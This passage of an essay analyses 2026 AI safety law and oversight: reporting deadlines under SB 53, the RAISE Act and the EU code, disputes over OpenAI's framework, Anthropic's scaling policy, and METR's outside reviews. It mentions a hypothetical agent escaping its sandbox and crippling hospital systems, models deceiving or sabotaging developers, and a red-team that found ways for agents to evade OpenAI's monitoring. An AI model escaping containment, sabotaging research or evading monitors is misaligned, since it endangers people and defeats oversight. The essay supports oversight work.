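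It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff. Soares reports that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety, and that the Commission had proposed adding 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for such a small staff.

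The Hugging Face break-in happened just before the enforcement powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The reporting deadline depends on when OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement, so the complaint does not prove that the company missed it. But it shows that a reporting rule achieves little if a regulator cannot find out when the reporting period began.

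### New York's RAISE Act and federal policy

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill replaces the original article with one that largely follows California's law.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers in New York must publish and follow a framework that covers much the same matters as California's, including internal governance. Every three months, they must also send a summary of risks from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The definition of a critical safety incident is essentially the same as California's, but developers must normally report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for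 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register their ownership and contact details with the department, which can write more rules.

The amended act has no whistleblower protections. An employee in New York who reports a broken framework may have to rely on the developer's own channel or on other laws.

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws like these. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by December 2026.

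Federal policy could change what developers have to do. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. Davis Polk found that no such standard existed when it reviewed the final RAISE Act.

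### The deadlines and an invented incident

| Event | California, SB 53 | EU code | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | 15 days | By type of harm, as below | 72 hours |
| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate deadline | 2 days | No separate deadline |
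| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | No separate deadline | 10 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | No separate deadline | 15 days | No separate deadline |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | No separate summary | Every 3 months, unless the department agrees otherwise |
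| Anonymous staff report | Monthly update to the employee, quarterly to officers and directors | No fixed deadline | No such duty |

Suppose a developer subject to all three regimes uses one of its public models as a coding agent inside the company. On Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff discover that the agent left its sandbox over the weekend and shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody seems to be hurt. On Thursday 4 March, the hospital tells the company that a patient has died because of delayed treatment.

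Under the EU code, the cyberattack alone requires a report by 6 March. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption is serious and irreversible, the deadline is 3 March. The deadline for reporting the death is 14 March, although the developer would presumably include it in an update to the first report.

The American duties start later. Monday's events are probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody is hurt and the agent has not deceived the developer. The 24-hour rule may not apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. The developer could therefore know that patients are in danger and have no duty under either state law to tell the authorities. Most companies would call the hospital immediately anyway, but an emergency reporting rule should apply before anyone is hurt.

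The death on Thursday changes this if the agent's escape counts as loss of control, a term SB 53 does not define. California's deadline is then 19 March. New York's 72 hours run "from a determination", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The report is therefore due on 7 March if the company makes that determination on Thursday, but apparently not until 14 March if its lawyers take a week to decide what loss of control means. If other patients are still in imminent danger on Thursday, both states require notice within 24 hours.

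None of these deadlines requires the developer to inform its own board. Directors would have to rely on the company's internal rules, or ask for the information on the basis of their duty of oversight under Delaware law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model at that level. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of safeguards, which included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

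Those measures mostly address misuse by people. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented those safeguards. If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admitted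 that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high level for cybersecurity, but it cautiously applied that level anyway. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, yet it concluded that the model fell short in that area, which avoided an extra set of safeguards. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for treating the two uncertainties differently, but a regulator should ask what they were.

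A court would first have to decide what the framework required on the day of the release. If the extra safeguards depended on autonomy, the court would then have to decide whether indirect tests were enough to rule autonomy out. OpenAI might be liable even if it sincerely believed it had complied, because the law's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance, not a failure to comply. An honest misreading of the framework could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

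The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed. The accusation against OpenAI therefore remains unresolved. Nobody with authority has settled what the disputed sentence means, so the next company with an ambiguous framework has no precedent to follow.

A similar argument began in July over the models that broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to meet the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Critics again had to work out from public documents whether a threshold applied, while the company held most of the evidence.

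### Why a binding framework might become vaguer

The dispute showed that fining companies for breaking their own safety commitments gives them a reason to make those commitments vague. A company that promises "we test for autonomy every three months" risks liability if it misses a test, but it would face almost no risk if it wrote "we assess relevant capabilities as appropriate" instead. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

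A developer can also keep its precise promises out of the binding document, as Anthropic can by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework. A developer may do this for innocent reasons, such as differing requirements across governments, but its most detailed promises may then be the hardest to enforce. SB 53 still prohibits misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so a false claim that a safeguard was working could violate the law, but it is harder to treat a broken promise as a false statement.

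Vague wording can also hurt the company that wrote it if it creates a definite duty but leaves the scope unclear. If OpenAI's framework had plainly stated that the extra safeguards depended on autonomy, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Lawyers who want certainty may therefore prefer clear rules, but a company can avoid the problem just as well by creating no definite duty.

Publication helps a little more. Anyone can compare a developer's framework with its rivals', and the developer must justify every material change, so weakening a promise at least attracts attention. The attention matters most to companies that care about their reputation for safety.

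The EU's answer is the strongest because it regulates what the framework contains, so a company cannot comply simply by promising less. Under the code, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also be state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. But "state of the art" and "appropriate" are vague, and the AI Office needs enough experts to challenge a developer's interpretation of them. New York's department could use its rule-making power in a similar way, though it has yet to show how far that power extends.

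An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Auditors could have compared what a company promised with what it did, and pointed out promises too vague to check. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

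## Outside review of whether commitments are kept

Without the audits that legislators removed from SB 53, developers in California largely choose who checks their work and what those people may see.

Outsiders can check a safety commitment in three ways. For Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons, an outsider reviewing procedure would check whether the company tested the filters, wrote the report and obtained the approvals that its policy calls for. A specialist reviewing substance would judge whether such filters make the danger as small as Anthropic believes. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, could check on an ordinary day whether the filters are on. The filters were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, and someone who read only the company's reports would have had no reason to suspect it.

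### The yearly check of procedure

Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The promise dates from October 2024, so a second review should be finished or nearly finished. No results appear to be public. Version 3.4 of the RSP does not require the company to name the reviewer, publish the results or show them to the board.

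The policy also doesn't list the main commitments. Obvious candidates are publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, giving the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and updating the board each quarter on reports of noncompliance. A reviewer with access to the minutes and emails could probably determine in a few days whether these were kept, and two honest reviewers would nearly always agree. Such a check would catch lapses like the late tests that Anthropic found when it first reviewed its own compliance in 2024.

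The check has become less useful since version 3.0 replaced lists of safeguards with arguments about risk, because a company could now pass it by writing a poor argument on time.

### When outsiders must examine the argument

Version 3.4 requires external review of a Risk Report if the public version is significantly redacted and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

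Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They also need reasons to be candid, so a team that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies does not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults the board on the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

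Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The executives normally approve a report before the board receives it, so the reviewers' comments may appear more than five weeks after that approval. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

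Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Several reviewers can divide the report as long as someone reads each section. They may not publish confidential details such as a model's size, but they may otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also assess whether the company's redactions to the public version are reasonable, and whether any redaction matters to a point on which they disagree with the company.

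These rules are good, but their trigger is bad because they require outside review of Anthropic's reasoning only after Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold. That conclusion is the part of its reasoning that most needs outside review.

### METR's earlier reviews

Anthropic has not waited for the rule to apply. METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the summer's break-ins, has reviewed Anthropic's risk analyses since 2025. The group began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which supplied the idea behind the RSP. METR therefore knows this kind of policy well, but it can hardly be neutral about whether the idea was good.

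METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

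The next review was much harsher. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had reason to distrust such answers, because experienced programmers in its 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely. The review suggests that METR was not trying to please Anthropic, and Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards.

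The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only its internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell whether a more damaging one went unpublished.

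### How METR measured the acceleration

The most thorough outside check so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned staff equal to about two and a half full-time employees, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's explanation that the data covered training, computing power, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

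METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The central public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so models that took different tests can be compared. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

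The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complex work.

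Access to unreleased models showed that progress had not just jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. No outsider could have discovered this from Anthropic's product announcements. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

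In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers would have to get about ten times as much done to double the rate of AI progress. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. The match is encouraging, but METR's own research is a reason not to put much weight on it.

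### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz and Cotra, the removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

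Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A cautious company should keep descriptions of how to speed up AI research private, but any company would also want to hide them from its competitors. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

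Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing was premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control. A confidential review can't do much to settle how to measure that risk, because other researchers cannot criticise evidence they have not seen. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. A less confrontational remedy would be to give a second group of reviewers the same evidence and publish whether they reach the same estimate.

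The assessment did let METR compare the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version, in which Anthropic reported a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

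METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is surely right. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to a threshold that matters under the policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out 83 days after the report, by which time Anthropic had released at least one newer model, Opus 5.5.

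### The threshold announcement of 10 November

Version 3.4 allows two ways of meeting the threshold for automated research. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", depends on the pace of progress.

| Condition for dramatic acceleration | METR's evidence |
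|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it achieved without significant help from AI | About 1.9 times the earlier rate on AECI, with an interval that includes two |
| Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | AI perhaps accounts for 80% of the current acceleration |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely | No obvious bottleneck in the next year, though the public cannot see the analysis |

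Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and at the doubled rate it would be 81-fold.

In a filing at the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current ones.

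The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so this basis is legitimate. It also means Anthropic does not have to decide whether METR was right about the July models. The order of events suggests METR's work influenced the announcement, but a company about to sell shares has its own reasons not to understate something so important to investors.

Now that the threshold has been met, Anthropic's commitments to delay models under certain competitive conditions can apply. Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop anything, and it did not automatically cause the pause in releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review what it reports about its security research, development logs and behaviour tests. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic redacts it as heavily as it redacted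 METR's evidence, the compulsory review should apply for the first time.

Anthropic could argue that the wording exempts it from compulsory review for now. Compulsory review depends on whether a report covers a highly capable *model*, while Anthropic says it met the threshold because of its expectations for future models. It could therefore claim that none of its current models is highly capable, a judgment the Responsible Scaling Officer would make. The argument would be weak, since it would exempt Anthropic from review just when Anthropic itself predicts that the danger is growing, and the trust could request a review anyway.

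### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

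The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. An evaluator at Anthropic lacks the legal powers those supervisors had, and can write a critical report or leave but cannot order the company to do anything.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

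Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also set up a business group in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one customer, but its evaluators will know that a damning report could embarrass colleagues who sell Anthropic's products.

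METR is better placed in this respect. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six team members received company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR still needs Anthropic's permission to be there, which the company can presumably withdraw.

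The November assessment is the main result so far, but METR did most of the work for it before this announcement and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Neither Accenture nor SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, appears to have published findings by early December. No embedded evaluator has yet published an account of whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which is what Amodei promised first. The new rules for isolating test environments would be a good place to start, because an evaluator could check them against real runs.

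### Outside checks at other developers

METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its most revealing published work on these companies is probably *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

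This exercise was narrower than the assessment at Anthropic but in some ways more useful, because testing a monitoring system shows clearly whether it catches an agent, and engineers can fix what it misses. An estimate of how fast research is accelerating may matter more to the public, but it doesn't point to an obvious fix. A developer needs both kinds of assessment, and the practical tests are easier to repeat each time it changes its systems.

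Formal promises elsewhere are looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for outside testing when the company decides a release warrants it. The EU code normally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, but these tests don't check whether developers kept their promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these arrangements gives outsiders a general right to publish what they find.

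### Grades based on public documents

Some organisations grade developers without access to their internal operations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. For governance, the panel considers factors such as a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies received a D or D−.

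SaferAI scores how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated no company's risk management better than weak. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here but later ranked well below it in the index. The rankings evidently depend a lot on the criteria, and small differences in rank mean little.

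These grades put pressure on companies that publish nothing, and they help readers who won't read a 186-page report. But the graders rely mainly on public documents and what companies choose to tell them, so they reward a well-written policy whether or not anyone follows it. Both graders ranked Anthropic first while its filters were not running on contractors' conversations. The grades also predate version 3.0 of the RSP and the incidents of 2026. An index could do more for accountability by giving companies no credit for promising an outside review until they publish the result.

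## Whether these arrangements change what companies do

A well-designed policy is worth little if the company would have behaved the same way without it. The argument that officers, board reports and oversight bodies make AI safer rests on five premises:

1. Somebody notices when a safeguard is missing or fails.
2. The news reaches a person who doesn't depend on the project going ahead.
3. That person can stop the activity.
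4. That person is willing to stop it.
5. The company does not rewrite the rule when keeping it becomes costly.

If each premise independently held 90% of the time, all of them would hold together about 59% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to about a third. These percentages are invented, and the premises are not independent, since directors who are willing to act also tend to ask more questions and so find out more. Even so, the weakest premise deserves the most work, because raising a premise from 50% to 75% would increase the chance that all of them hold by half, while raising one from 90% to 100% would increase it by only a ninth.

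The chain leaves out one benefit, that people may take more care when a published promise is at stake. The best direct evidence for this comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's responsible officer and led the writing of version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the RSP. Researchers gave priority to the filters against biological and chemical weapons largely because the policy put pressure on them. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the company's products, other staff had to handle customers who wanted exemptions, and partners who sell the models had to run the same filters. The officer met regularly with many departments to keep this work on track.

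Karnofsky has an interest in the company's reputation because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he admits he is not sure the goal deserved so much effort, which makes his account more believable. His example is weaker than he may have known, because when he published it in February 2026, the filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for nine months. The promise evidently changed the company's behavior only where people were looking.

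### From noticing a failure to stopping it

In 2026, companies did worst at noticing failures. The contractor filters, the January break-in and the Philadelphia tip all went unnoticed for months. These are only the failures that someone eventually found, so the true record is presumably worse.

A strict rule can make a company less willing to admit that the rule applies. Better monitoring would help, but it cannot fix that reluctance. Under the old RSP, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have needed very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI notes that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it, and Karnofsky says the company's risk assessments felt "subject to distortive pressures".

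There is less evidence on whether news of failures reaches someone independent. OpenAI's unapproved GPT-4 test in India shows how badly such reporting can fail. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic's directors heard about any of the summer's incidents. METR learned a lot about Anthropic's pace of research, but only because the company invited it in.

OpenAI's safety committee probably has the clearest power to stop a release. But OpenAI's 2023 board crisis showed that directors with all the legal power they need can still lose if the staff and the main investor refuse to cooperate. Anthropic's trustees would need even more support because they must usually act through the directors.

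The evidence of willingness to intervene at OpenAI is Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays. At Anthropic, there is no publicly known case of the officer, board or trust refusing anything. Dario Amodei did say in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, but that was before the company had an RSP or a responsible officer. If Anthropic's executives would have been cautious anyway, their caution is not evidence that the formal arrangements work.

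### What happened when banks appointed risk officers

AI companies have had such officers for only three years, and there are too few companies to compare statistically. Banks have had them for much longer.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) studied 74 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. It used an index to rate the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its five best-paid executives and was highly paid relative to the chief executive, or if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. The study measured the danger of extreme losses by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

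Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with smaller extreme losses in the next. This is good evidence that strong risk officers and low risk go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because a cautious bank will probably both hire a strong risk officer and make fewer reckless loans. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss this possibility.

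Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. They measured performance rather than safety, but in a banking crisis the two are closely related.

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, makes named managers legally answerable. Firms must write down what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators must approve the most senior appointments, and can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

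The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in December 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own supervisor and had reason to give a favourable answer. The other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed the banks' experience in 2019 and found that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Neither review measured whether banks took fewer risks.

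Individual cases are more informative. In 2018 regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a new colleague. Staley kept the job until 2021. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. Abarca had not made sure that the contractor running it was ready. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on a contractor's network in much the same way in 2026, and no public document names the person at either company who should have checked it.

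The findings about seniority and reporting directly to the board probably apply to AI companies too, since they concern how people behave in organisations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's officer, is senior, and he would score well on an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's, which uses high pay as a sign of influence. But his wealth comes from founding the company whose models he has to approve, which also makes him less independent.

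Other features of banking do not apply to AI labs. Banks lose money often enough for researchers to compare them, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes. A bank's risk officer can draw on decades of loan records, and supervisors check the results. Under Britain's regime, public officials can remove someone from the industry, whereas Anthropic's officer answers to colleagues.

Even a legal regime can weaken. The original plan for Britain's senior managers regime would have presumed managers responsible for breaches in their area unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that a manager did not take such steps. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. Some of that burden may well have been useless paperwork. Banks had to persuade a government to change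 their rules, whereas an AI company can change its own safety framework with a board vote.

### The footnote of May 2025

The most direct test of whether Anthropic keeps a burdensome rule came when it first had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards, which included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy changed a footnote on which thieves the standard had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

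Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to lowering a requirement just before having to meet it.

The change mattered because an engineer with permission to use the weights is already past most of the defences, and Anthropic's policy had seemed to promise protection against such insiders unless a state was involved.

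Karnofsky later explained that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against even skilled technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. He thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard even without some of the controls it worked hardest on, such as limits on how much data could leave its systems.

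On the stricter reading, Anthropic probably could not have met its own standard by the release date, and would have had to delay the model or admit that it had broken the policy. On the looser reading, the amendment only clarified what many people already believed. Both readings were apparently common inside the company until a few days before the rule took effect, which is too late for an important security standard to still be ambiguous.

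Anthropic published the amended text and recorded the change in a log, and its policy required the board to approve changes. But following this procedure does not answer the objection that the company changed the rule because it was about to become inconvenient. Anthropic could have kept the old footnote, stated that it did not yet meet the standard for insiders, and asked the board to approve an exception with an end date. This would have allowed the same release, and directors could have asked in the autumn about the standard Anthropic had not yet met.

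### How version 3.0 removed the harder promises

Nine months later, Anthropic made a much larger change. In version 3.0, it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause.

The timing again looks suspicious. Under one of the old thresholds, AI R&D-4, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining the main risks of a model with goals of its own and how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". On 24 February, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement.

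On 10 February, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, even though it had determined that the old rule did not apply. It then made broader risk reports a regular duty. The company no longer had to show that it had reduced a particular risk to an acceptable level, but it now had to describe all its main risks.

Anthropic has continued to revise the rules since then. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to the policy since the previous report in February, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Each change may have been an improvement, but readers have to work out how far a threshold moved before they can tell whether the models came closer to it between the two reports.

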